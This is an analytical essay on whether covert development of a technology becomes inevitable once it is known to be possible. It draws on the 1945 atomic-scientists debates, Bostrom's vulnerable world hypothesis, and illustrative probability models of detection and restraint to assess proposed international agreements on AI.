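# Is Covert Development Inevitable Once a Technology Is Known to Be Possible?

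## What the argument claims and where it came from

Covert development means building a technology while hiding the work from other states or from inspectors. Governments have done this with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it is a concern for most arms-control treaties. Many people go further and argue that once a technology is known to be possible, some actor will build it in secret, so an agreement not to build it must fail. Today they often have in mind superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) calls the belief that superintelligence is inevitable widespread and argues that it is false.

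Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. People learn that the thing is possible.
2. Many of them can then work out how to make it.
3. At least one of those will want to.
4. That one can hide the work until it is finished.
5. So a prohibition fails.

One can accept any of these steps and still doubt the next, so the following sections take them in turn. Steps 2 to 4 must all hold for the same actor. A country with many capable laboratories may not want to break the agreement, a government that wants to break it may lack the engineers, and a group small enough to hide may be too small to finish the work. The phrase "at least one" makes this requirement easy to overlook, because a long list of candidates can make covert development seem nearly certain even though only those that meet all three conditions count.

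The word "fails" in step 5 is ambiguous too. Defection means breaking an agreement, or a shared restraint, that others are keeping. One defection breaks the rule, but a ban that stops nineteen states and delays the twentieth by fifteen years has still achieved something. How much depends on what a lone violator can do with a head start. Frederick Dunn, who directed the Institute of International Studies at Yale, thought a lone violator with atomic bombs could do almost anything. In the introduction to *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, he wrote that a state which secretly made bombs could impose its will on all those that kept their word: "The more states observed the agreement, the greater the reward to the transgressor."

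### Three senses of "inevitable"

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that somebody is certain to build it eventually, given enough centuries and no collapse of civilisation. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back.) They may mean that somebody is likely to build it within a policy-relevant period, before an agreement has had time to achieve what its parties wanted. Or they may mean that somebody is bound to build it in secret, whatever the parties sign and however they check compliance.

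It is easy to slide from one meaning to another. Suppose a minister explains why she will not sign a treaty against a new weapon: "Nobody can un-invent it. It's coming, whatever we do. And if we stop, the other side will finish theirs in a bunker and we'll hear about it too late." Her first claim sets no date and is probably true. "It's coming" implies that the weapon will arrive during her working life, but she offers no evidence of how fast anyone could build it. Her last sentence describes a particular programme that escapes notice from start to finish, and her only support for it is that nobody can un-invent things.

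A example with made-up numbers shows how much these claims differ. If the chance that somebody builds the weapon is 2% in any given year, the chance that it appears within two centuries is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. Within ten years it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If one builder in four would stay hidden to the end, the chance of a secret success in that decade is below 5%. Believers in inevitability can fairly reply that the yearly chance will rise as parts get cheaper and skills spread. That may well be true of some technologies, but the fact that a technology is possible doesn't establish how likely it is to be built each year.

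### "No secret": the scientists of 1945

The first two steps go back to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Eight weeks before Hiroshima, seven scientists at its Chicago laboratory wrote a secret memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They warned that secrecy could protect the United States for a few years at most, since physicists in Britain, France, Germany and Russia already knew the basic facts. They expected an arms race to start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration." If international control looked unlikely, they saw a reason to hold the bomb back, since rivals would then enter the race reluctantly and on guesswork, without knowing that the "thing does work."

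Some of their colleagues wanted to go further. Thorfin Hogness, who had directed the laboratory's chemistry division, recalled a few months later in the University of Chicago Magazine that one proposal was never to explode the bomb, even as a test. Other countries might then assume that the project had failed and not try to build a bomb themselves. The objections were that the secret would get out, that forgoing the bomb might lead to more American deaths, and that the government would have to account for the two billion dollars it had spent.

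These scientists hoped to protect feasibility knowledge, which is knowing that a thing can be done without knowing how. The bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone that an atomic bomb could be built. That autumn, a group calling itself the Atomic Scientists of Chicago wrote in a statement printed in Time's *International Heads Up* that the greatest secret about the bomb had been "the fact that it was possible to develop it successfully." They added that other countries should be able to make one in two to five years.

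The American government had also revealed part of how to build the bomb. On 12 August 1945, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, released an official history containing much of the basic science (Krepon, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). In the best-known comment on what was left to hide, Bernard Brodie, the political scientist who edited *The Absolute Weapon* and wrote its chapters on the bomb, observed that the armed services had always held that the only way to keep a device secret was to "keep the fact of its existence secret." For the bomb, that had ended on 6 August. The official history described five processes for making bomb material, all of them successful as far as the Americans had taken them, so a rival could pick the most promising and put all its effort there.

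President Truman largely agreed. In a message to Congress on 3 October, he called the essential theory "already widely known" and said that foreign research could eventually catch up (Truman Library, 1945).

The slogan "no secret" hid a real disagreement, though. Besides feasibility knowledge, a builder needs design knowledge, the part of the "how" that people can write down: which process to choose, what dimensions and materials to use, and which approaches fail. A builder also needs tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and from each other that documents do not capture. In *Loose Talk*, the historian of science Shapin (2021) connects this to the distinction between knowing-that and knowing-how, which the philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew in the same years. Ryle held that nobody can derive knowing-how from knowing-that.

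Groves put his faith in the difficulty of engineering. He told a public meeting that the bomb was a problem for the grandchildren of those present, and when someone objected that the scientists disagreed, he replied that they did not understand the problem. Brodie thought other powers would be producing bombs in five to ten years. Hogness, for all his impatience with secrecy, partly shared Groves's view of where the difficulty lay. The United States could hand over all its basic science, he wrote, and conceivably not bring another country's first bomb forward by one day, because factories and technical expertise would be the bottleneck. So the scientists' confidence rested on independent rediscovery, which means reaching the same invention without access to the first inventor's work, and they expected it to take years of industrial effort. (The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested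 its first bomb in August 1949.)

Brodie's forecast concerned whether other nations would be able to make the bomb if they chose, and he left open whether they would choose to. People who cite the "no secret" claim tend to drop this qualification. The ability to build a weapon or technology that one has chosen not to build is called latent capability, and step 2 of the argument establishes only that.

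### From "no secret" to controlling uranium

The scientists still called for control. Daniel Garisto's history of their lobbying campaign quotes its slogan: "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" A committee chaired by Albert Einstein gave the same reasoning in six statements, published in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946). The third was that other nations could rediscover the secret processes independently. The sixth was that the only solution was international control of atomic energy and, eventually, the abolition of war. If knowledge was going to spread regardless, governments would have to control something other than knowledge.

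A board of five consultants to the State Department studied how atomic energy could be controlled internationally. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the board, which reported to a committee under Dean Acheson, so its report is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) started with the obvious scheme, in which nations outlaw atomic bombs and inspectors check that they comply. They decided unanimously that it offered no security. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant was for. Guarding against diversion at a single uranium-separation plant would take about 300 inspectors. Inspectors would not know what to look for if a secret factory ran on a principle they had never heard of.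 Fear that a neighbour was cheating would also give each state a strong reason to start a secret programme.

The board's solution relied on the physical fact that nobody could make bomb material without uranium. Thorium could be used too, but only by someone who already had uranium. As far as geologists knew, rich uranium deposits occurred only in special conditions, which limited the areas that anyone would have to watch. The board therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all the uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material, and that nobody else should have the right to do either. Inspectors would no longer have to determine what a mine was for, because opening one without the Authority would be illegal in itself. The board called such a violation a "red light" that needed no further evidence. Information could then circulate, and *The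 Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that "knowledge will become general" in the years after the plan takes effect.

Brodie was less sure that uranium would be so easy to monopolize. He pointed out that ore made up such a small part of the cost of a bomb that poor deposits would serve, and that vast quantities of granite contained between a fifth of an ounce and an ounce of uranium per ton. His point weakens the plan but doesn't defeat it, because a state that relied on granite would have to mine a great deal of it, which would be hard to hide.

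In its report, the board agreed with much of the case that prohibition is hopeless. It accepted that others would learn to make the bomb, thought rivalry would supply the motive, and allowed that even a vast effort might stay hidden. It disagreed about step 5, because the parties to an agreement choose what to make illegal, and a good choice makes step 4 much harder for the cheater. It sought only arrangements that would hold "for the next decade or two."

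Nobody ever tried the plan. *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein 2013) describes how Bernard Baruch took a modified version to the United Nations that June. Baruch wanted penalties fixed in advance, with no veto over them, and the United States would keep its bombs until the Soviet Union had shown that it was not building any. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a ban under which the Americans would disarm first and each state would police itself. By September Baruch was telling Truman that no agreement was in sight. Stalin's scientists were secretly working on a bomb throughout. Congress, meanwhile, had passed an Atomic Energy Act that, in Shapin's account, sought to guard knowledge rather than material, the reverse of what the board had advised. The episode is evidence that control is hard to agree on, but much weaker evidence about whether the mechanism would have worked, since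 the Soviet programme broke no agreement and evaded no Authority.

### Detection, verification and enforcement

The quarrel over Baruch's version involved three tasks that people often confuse. Detection is finding a hidden project by any means, such as a defector's story or an aerial photograph, with or without the host's consent. Verification is using agreed or unilateral methods to give one party grounds for confidence that another is complying. In 1945 the Franck committee had suggested one such method, an exact account of what happened to every pound of uranium mined. Enforcement is stopping or punishing a violator once others have found one. Baruch insisted on enforcement, while Gromyko's plan included neither international enforcement nor international verification.

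None of these has to be perfect to be useful. In a declaration of 15 November 1945, also in the Truman Library, Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself guarantee against a nation bent on aggression, but they still asked for inspection "to protect complying states against the hazards of violations and evasions." Barnard and colleagues set a more exact standard, which was that warning signs had to appear early enough for other nations to act. By that standard, a ten-year project that stays hidden for only three years has failed to stay covert.

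### What AI has in place of uranium

The closest equivalent to uranium in AI is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The chips process data, or the model's scored attempts at tasks, and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The largest runs use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one unit is the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Undeclared compute means AI chips that their owners have not reported, although an agreement requires them to.

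Present-day writers start from much the same premise as the scientists of 1945 but disagree about whether anything can serve as a point of control the way uranium did. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and his co-authors recommended an international deal with a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they want AI companies to be open about everything except their model weights, so that outsiders can check the work, and they offer this as the alternative to companies "racing each other in secrecy."

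*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay from the same year, takes the opposite view. Its author argues that some research programmes look exactly like ordinary AI development or safety work until they cross the line. The author also argues that somebody might reach superintelligence unnoticed, whereas nobody can win a nuclear war in secret, because everyone would know within minutes that a state had used a nuclear weapon.

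The comparison is a little unfair because it sets the use of the bomb against the development of AI, and the consultants of 1946 were worried about development too. They also knew that dangerous work can look innocent, so they proposed forbidding the activity regardless of its purpose. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on large training runs, whatever the developer says they are for. This would work only if the dangerous step needs a great deal of compute. If a small group could take that step with a few racks of ordinary chips and a clever enough program, inspectors would have nothing like a uranium mine to look for.

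## The case that someone will always build it in secret

The consultants of 1946 could build their plan around uranium because nobody can make an atomic bomb without it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what would have happened if the bomb had needed no scarce ingredient. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom warns that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent", and he thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball so far through luck rather than wise policy.

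### A bomb made of glass and metal

On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Lord Rutherford had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning that idea into a weapon took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. In a scenario he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom supposes that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

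In that world Szilard would want other physicists to stop publishing anything that pointed towards the discovery. Few would listen unless he gave a reason, but explaining himself would spread the idea. Something similar may have happened with AI. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Nielsen suspects that early warnings about AI's dangers inspired several power-oriented people to start what became the leading AI companies.

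Bostrom then supposes that Szilard persuades the American government to ban nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. Physics departments close, and everyone wonders why. Displaced students try to guess the secret. Some guess right, and some of those want to impress their friends with it. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret on principle. Spies carry it abroad, where scientists would have found it anyway. Confiscating the ingredients works no better, because glass and metal are everywhere. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities, live without electricity or glass, and face execution on the spot for possessing banned materials.

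The story is convincing because Bostrom has removed every bottleneck from it. It shows that no ordinary prohibition could stop some conceivable technologies, but whether a real technology is like that depends on how hard it is to make and how much harm one success does. Bostrom varies both factors. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, he thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

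It would last only a few years in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which is roughly how the world is now. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal. They also have no reliable way to solve global problems together when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

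Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

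### Whether everything possible gets built

Bostrom (2009) gave a reason to doubt that a government could leave one dangerous technology undeveloped while continuing to develop others. In *The Future of Humanity*, he conjectured that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He called this the "technological completion conjecture" and repeated the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

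By his reasoning, a ban on one technology becomes harder to police if science in general is allowed to continue. As instruments and theory improve, somebody eventually reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the forbidden route becomes so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". Work that once needed a factory can then be done in a garage.

Bostrom saw two ways he could be wrong. Some capabilities might stay out of reach however long people tried, and others might be within reach but never developed. He also noted that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. People who borrow the conjecture tend to make it stronger. *Technological completion conjecture*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, drops the words "important" and "basic" and extends the conjecture to all the technological capabilities that physics allows. This broader version conflicts with Nielsen's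 expectation that most technologies will never be discovered because there are so many possible devices. Bostrom's version does not, since people could still find some way to do each of the important things.

In any case, the conjecture has no date in it, so it supports only the claim that somebody will build the thing eventually.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković objects instead that the urn makes invention look random. A good mechanic can find the fault in a car without knowing every part, because he has a rough map of how the parts depend on each other. Ćirković thinks researchers could map possible technologies in the same way, find the dangerous ones ahead of time, and leave them alone. But publishing such a map would tell anyone who wanted to know which technologies are feasible, so its makers would face Szilard's dilemma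 on a larger scale.

### Competition and the people who abstain

Bostrom's apocalyptic residual explains why somebody might want to destroy a city, but not why a government would build a weapon it would rather no one had. For that, believers in inevitability can turn to Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, the view that technology drives history more than human choices do.

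In a February 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe agreed with opponents of determinism that technology only opens a door, but added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through." He describes a process of selection. Every group may ignore a new technology until one adopts it and gains an advantage. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group, so after long enough nearly everyone left is an adopter, whatever people originally wanted. Fighting can be rare, because governments anticipate the contest and act early.

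In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Solstad make the related argument that competition between countries makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology, because they fear attack or coercion by others.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In his telling, the regime gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. The policy lasted roughly two hundred years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships that could move upwind without sails. He shelled the shore as a demonstration, gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. After some fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from Western industry.

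The example supports Dafoe's mechanism, but it also shows how slowly the mechanism can work. Japan nearly un-invented the gun within its own borders, and this lasted two centuries because Japan was an island and nobody strong enough had yet chosen to interfere. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined considerably in the modern era. Perry also acted openly, and his ships changed Japanese policy because the Japanese could see them.

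Selection therefore explains why rivals would want to build the technology much better than it explains how they could keep it hidden. If every serious rival abstains, nobody has an advantage for the others to match. But a government often cannot tell whether its rivals are abstaining, and a mistaken suspicion can push it to build just as a real secret programme would, as the consultants of 1946 feared.

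### Twenty actors and thirty years

Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. He says it almost follows from the law of large numbers that somebody there would blow up a city. Each person has only a tiny chance of wanting to, but there are billions of people. The same reasoning applies to countries and laboratories.

Suppose that N actors could build a forbidden technology, and that in any year each has a chance q of completing it in secret. One actor fails in one year with probability 1 − q. Over T years there are N × T such chances, and if they are independent, every one of them fails with probability (1 − q)^(NT). The chance of at least one success is therefore:

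1 − (1 − q)^(NT)

With 20 actors and 30 years there are 600 chances, one per actor per year. If q is 1%, the probability that at least one actor succeeds is about 99.8%. If q is 0.1%, it is about 45%. These inputs are invented, as are those in the following table, which covers shorter periods and fewer actors.

| Actors and period | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 actors, 30 years | 99.8% | 45% | 5.8% |
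| 20 actors, 10 years | 87% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 3 actors, 30 years | 60% | 8.6% | 0.9% |

A believer in inevitability can point to the middle column. An actor with a 0.1% chance of success each year would take a thousand years on average to succeed, but with twenty such actors, the chance that at least one succeeds within a working lifetime is close to even. A sceptic can reply that the probability ranges from near certainty to about one in seventeen along the top row alone, and that nobody knows which column describes the real world.

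To succeed, an actor has to start a programme, keep it hidden and make it work, so q is the product of three probabilities. Suppose the chance of starting in a given year is 5%, half of such programmes would stay hidden to the end, and 40% of those would work. Then q is 1%. If better inspection, weaker motives and tighter control of materials halved all three numbers, q would drop to 0.125% and the 30-year figure would fall from 99.8% to about 53%. Covert success within 30 years would still be slightly more likely than not.

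The formula is valid only if the actors' chances are independent, so that one country's choice doesn't help predict another's and this year's failure doesn't help predict next year's. But governments watch each other and respond to the same events. Suppose a treaty is equally likely to hold or collapse. If it holds, nobody builds anything, and if it collapses, each actor's yearly chance is 2%. The average is still 1%, as in the first column, but the chance of at least one success over thirty years is now only about 50%, because nobody can succeed unless the treaty collapses. In the extreme case, where all twenty behave as a single actor, it is about 26%.

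This kind of correlation isn't always reassuring, since a single crisis can make everyone more likely to cheat at once. But if what everyone does depends on whether the treaty holds, counting potential cheaters is a poor way to forecast cheating.

The formula also assumes that q stays constant. If q starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year, as inspectors learn where to look or governments lose interest, the 30-year figure is about 63%, and it barely rises after that because q has become so small. Someone who thinks covert development is inevitable will answer that q is more likely to rise. If it starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth each year, the 30-year figure climbs from 45% to about 96%. There is a serious argument for expecting q to rise in AI. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the basic method for training neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, was known long before computing was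 cheap enough to make it useful. He argued that once computing is cheap enough for any doctoral student to experiment, somebody will soon make the breakthrough.

Ćirković thinks q can be lowered by changing what people want. He objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, and argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise many of its members, so limiting those regimes and ideologies would shrink the residual. Bostrom had already considered this kind of remedy and was not very hopeful. He estimated that halving the residual might cut the risk from mass-destruction technologies open to individuals by only 5% or 10%. If one attacker is enough to destroy civilisation, going from two thousand potential attackers to one thousand barely reduces the risk, and nobody knows in advance how many attackers a new technology would require. He was more hopeful where only a few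 powerful states have the capability, because a change in the attitudes of even two or three of them could change the outcome.

So the believers' arithmetic is strongest for technologies that huge numbers of people could use. For a project that only a handful of governments could attempt, the governments' decisions are closely linked, and one has to look at those governments rather than at the arithmetic.

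### Builders who mean well

This can happen even when everyone means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who care only about the common good, each able to take a step that would affect all the others. They show that if each agent acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best.

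When any laboratory can act alone, the decision falls to whichever is most optimistic. Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to run, and each laboratory, after an honest review, has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. With twenty laboratories judging independently, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though each is as careful as before. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone on the whole, but describes the same mechanism, in which people who underestimate the harm are the most likely to act.

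Those who think covert development is inevitable can explain the motive for it better by good intentions than by fanaticism. A team that breaks a moratorium on a line of research may sincerely think that its own version is harmless, or that it must finish before someone less scrupulous does. It may hide the work because it believes this and expects that inspectors wouldn't understand.

The 64% figure also depends heavily on the assumption that laboratories err independently. Laboratories that share their evidence will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the 64%, and they may also catch each other's mistakes, which lowers the original 5%. Bostrom and his co-authors argue for a principle of conformity, under which agents would give weight to the group's judgment instead of each acting alone. An agreement not to build something is a formal way of doing that. Members of a secret project,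 however, are cut off from outside criticism, so they are unusually likely to keep believing whatever made them start.

### The argument applied to AI

Dafoe advises one of the companies building advanced AI. In the interview, he answered people who say that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking) is not foreordained, and who worry that talk of inevitability stops citizens from imagining something else. Dafoe replied that giving reformers "a naive model of what's possible" does not help them. He would rather they put their effort where competition will not simply counteract it. He did not claim that every attempt at control must fail. He called it very important to develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, but doubted how often anyone can manage it.

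The Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* (2026) argues against two proposals for restraining AI development. Against the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's call for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it objects that four more countries have acquired the bomb since that treaty came into being, and adds, "It won't rein in AI either." Against a bill proposed by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to outlaw the building of additional AI computing power in the United States, it argues that other countries would overtake America's leading companies and that "Unilateral disarmament does not work".

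The reply to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez is about open competition. A country that has promised nothing has no need to hide its work, so the chance that it will continue is a reason to doubt a halt by the United States alone, but a much weaker reason to doubt an agreement that includes the other main developers. The reply to Mallaby does concern agreements, but in it the critic also says that most American allies stopped short of building nuclear weapons because they trusted the United States to defend them. If so, outside guarantees lowered the chance that those countries would try, whereas the pessimistic calculation treats that chance as fixed.

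Other opponents of a pause expect research to go underground. They picture illegal laboratories in the countries that have paused, renting computers over the internet from countries that haven't. The least cautious researchers would join these laboratories or emigrate, and the work would continue with less attention to safety. The pause would also become harder to enforce each year as hardware gets cheaper.

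This is the most specific version of the argument as applied to AI, and it is testable. It assumes that enough chips can be rented outside the agreement, that their owners will not ask what they are for, and that the hidden team can keep up with what the forbidden research requires. If the agreement covers nearly all large data centres, the first assumption fails, unless a few ordinary machines would be enough.

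### Bostrom's conclusion and Nielsen's reply

Bostrom favours discouraging particular lines of work, such as a laser method of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. People who repeat that nobody can un-invent things usually reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that control is hopeless. Bostrom does reject a general halt to technology, which he thinks would be unrealistic and a catastrophe in itself. But he writes that even if every bad technology were bound to arrive eventually, it could still help to "buy a little time", especially if defences arrived first.

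He thinks dealing with the remaining vulnerabilities would require two things the world lacks: policing good enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. He illustrates the policing with a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, and an AI system checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. He says little about the dangers of such a system because he considers them already well known. Anyone who uses his premises to dismiss an AI agreement has to explain why his proposed remedy of more inspection and enforcement would be useless for AI.

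Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but is much more reluctant about the remedy. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to find capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. He once took this for granted but now has doubts. To show why past experience offers limited comfort, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry, one of them could set the sand alight and start a fire that spread across the planet.

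Despite his doubts, Nielsen does not endorse the freedom tag. Given the record of the Stasi and the KGB, he is not sure the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its harms. He suspects there are other solutions, though he doesn't yet know which is the most promising. One idea he explores is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system that could detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, mathematical where possible and practical elsewhere. He offers no design, but he is encouraged that governments have built most surveillance systems for their own benefit and with little outside oversight, because that leaves many better designs untried.

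## The case that restraint and verification can hold

Bostrom wants more policing because he assumes that somebody will always try. One answer to the inevitability argument is that this assumption is wrong, because people who can build a technology often don't, even when it looks valuable. Another is that some governments would cheat, but the others could usually find the project and stop it in time.

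Restraint and verification can fail separately. Good inspection might stop governments even if they all wanted superintelligence, and a ban could hold without effective inspection among governments that had no wish to break it.

### Being able to build something and leaving it alone

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which governments or firms delayed, dropped or never built a technology that people expected. They include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have started or considered. He calls the record imperfect, but finds it better than one would predict from the states' interests.

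Maas suspects that restraint has been more common than the known record suggests. People remember new weapons and collapsed treaties, but a weapon that never got past the design stage is barely recorded, if at all. When people do come across such a case, they tend to assume that the weapon was unworkable and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases Maas finds that the causes were infighting between agencies, diplomatic bargaining, treaty commitments or real worry about the risks. Governments can influence these causes, so they matter to anyone designing an agreement.

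A list of known cases leaves out abandoned proposals, but it also leaves out programmes that nobody ever discovered, so it cannot establish how often someone secretly went ahead.

Jeffrey Heninger and Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, use the phrase "resisted technological temptation" for a technology that people had strong incentives to pursue but didn't. Heninger thinks many people wrongly assume that only a catastrophe or a global police state could stop AI. He thinks ordinary regulation can stall one industry while the rest of society carries on, as it did with American nuclear power. He points out that most innovation in a field happens in one or a few cities, and that when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it typically doesn't reappear in another country. He also thinks it is much easier to prevent an invention than to prevent its spread, since people copying it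 already have the designs and can see the benefits. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence is more likely to work before anyone has built it than the nuclear record suggests.

Heninger's evidence covers pauses of about fifty years, and he doesn't claim that it is strong evidence about pauses of a thousand. Fifty years is long enough for most agreements anyone has proposed. Maas himself raises a more serious limit, which is that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to assemble and earned nothing until it was finished, when a single institution owned the whole line of work, or when the public disliked it. Several AI companies compete, and they can sell each model while developing the next. The history therefore refutes the claim that people always build what they can, but gives much weaker grounds for expecting restraint in AI.

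### Racing because others will

Many who reject inevitability also argue that belief in it is partly self-fulfilling, because each developer races in the expectation that the others will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, reporting that he has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, made a similar point about politics in a comment on Sharpe's essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). She argued that advocates who treat a moratorium as unrealistic make it more so, because "What's realistic is to some extent what the public says is realistic."

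Whether a belief can fulfil itself in this way depends on what each side would do if it were sure what the other would do. Suppose each of two governments scores the possible outcomes: 10 if both hold back, 7 if it builds alone, 3 if both build, and 0 if only the other builds. Let p be its estimate of the chance that the other will build. Holding back is then worth 10(1 − p) on average, and building is worth 7(1 − p) + 3p, so holding back is better whenever p is below one half. If each government puts the chance at 40%, both will hold back, but if each puts it at 60%, both will build and think they judged each other correctly.

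If building alone scores 12 instead of 7, because a lone builder would dominate the world, racing is the better choice whatever p is. Reassurance by itself doesn't change that, so an agreement has to make building alone less attractive or less likely to succeed.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who commented on the same essay, doubted that there was a coordination problem. He argued that an AI system that killed everyone would kill its builders too, so no company can gain by pushing the danger onto others. In his view, companies go ahead because they disagree with their critics about the size of the risk and the value of the benefits. If he is right, a company would not slow down because its rivals promised to stop, and someone would have to change the company's mind about the danger. Musk's explanation counts against this, but one founder's account of his own motives is weak evidence about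 a whole industry.

Even where expectations do drive the race, one country can't end it by stopping alone. Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in that discussion that an American pause would let China close the gap, leaving both countries less time for safety work when they needed it most. He compared such a pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and then facing extortion from Russia and China. Another commenter suggested that a pause by one side might still help, because the other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, see less need to hurry and pause too, or slow down because it no longer had a leader to copy. Shulman saw some truth in the last of these but still expected the gap to close. He supports an international agreement with enough backing to last, which would require verification.

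### What a yearly chance of discovery does

The pessimists' q combines the chances that an actor starts a programme, hides it and makes it work. People who rely on verification also count the chance that others stop a project once they have found it. Let a be the chance that an actor attempts the project during the life of an agreement, u the chance that the project finishes before anyone finds it, and f the chance that a project others have found goes on to finish anyway. If the work would succeed when left alone, the chance that this actor gets the technology is:

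a × [u + (1 − u) × f]

A covert project can succeed because nobody detects it or because nobody stops it once it is detected. To estimate u, the probability that it goes undetected, suppose the project takes T years and inspectors and spies together have the same chance d of finding it each year. Then u = (1 − d)^T. A five-year project has a 59% chance of finishing undetected if the yearly chance of detection is 10%, a 17% chance if it is 30%, and a 3% chance if it is 50%.

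| Length of project | d = 10% | d = 30% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 81% | 49% | 25% |
| 5 years | 59% | 17% | 3% |
| 10 years | 35% | 3% | 0.1% |

Inspectors who have a 30% chance of detecting a covert project each year will miss it in most years, but they will still catch about five out of six five-year projects before they finish. Slowing a project also gives inspectors more time to find it. If their yearly chance is 10%, stretching a project from five years to ten cuts the chance that it finishes undetected from 59% to 35%. To achieve the same with a five-year project, they would have to raise their yearly chance to 19%. This is one reason to control chips or uranium even if some get through, since shortages make projects take longer.

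A pessimist could fairly object that the calculation treats the chance of detection in each year as independent. Suppose half of all secret projects are hidden too well ever to be found, while inspectors have a 60% chance each year of finding each of the rest. The average chance of detection in the first year is still 30%, but slightly more than half of the projects finish undetected, instead of 17%. A government that had caught several clumsy cheaters could easily overestimate its chance of catching a careful one.

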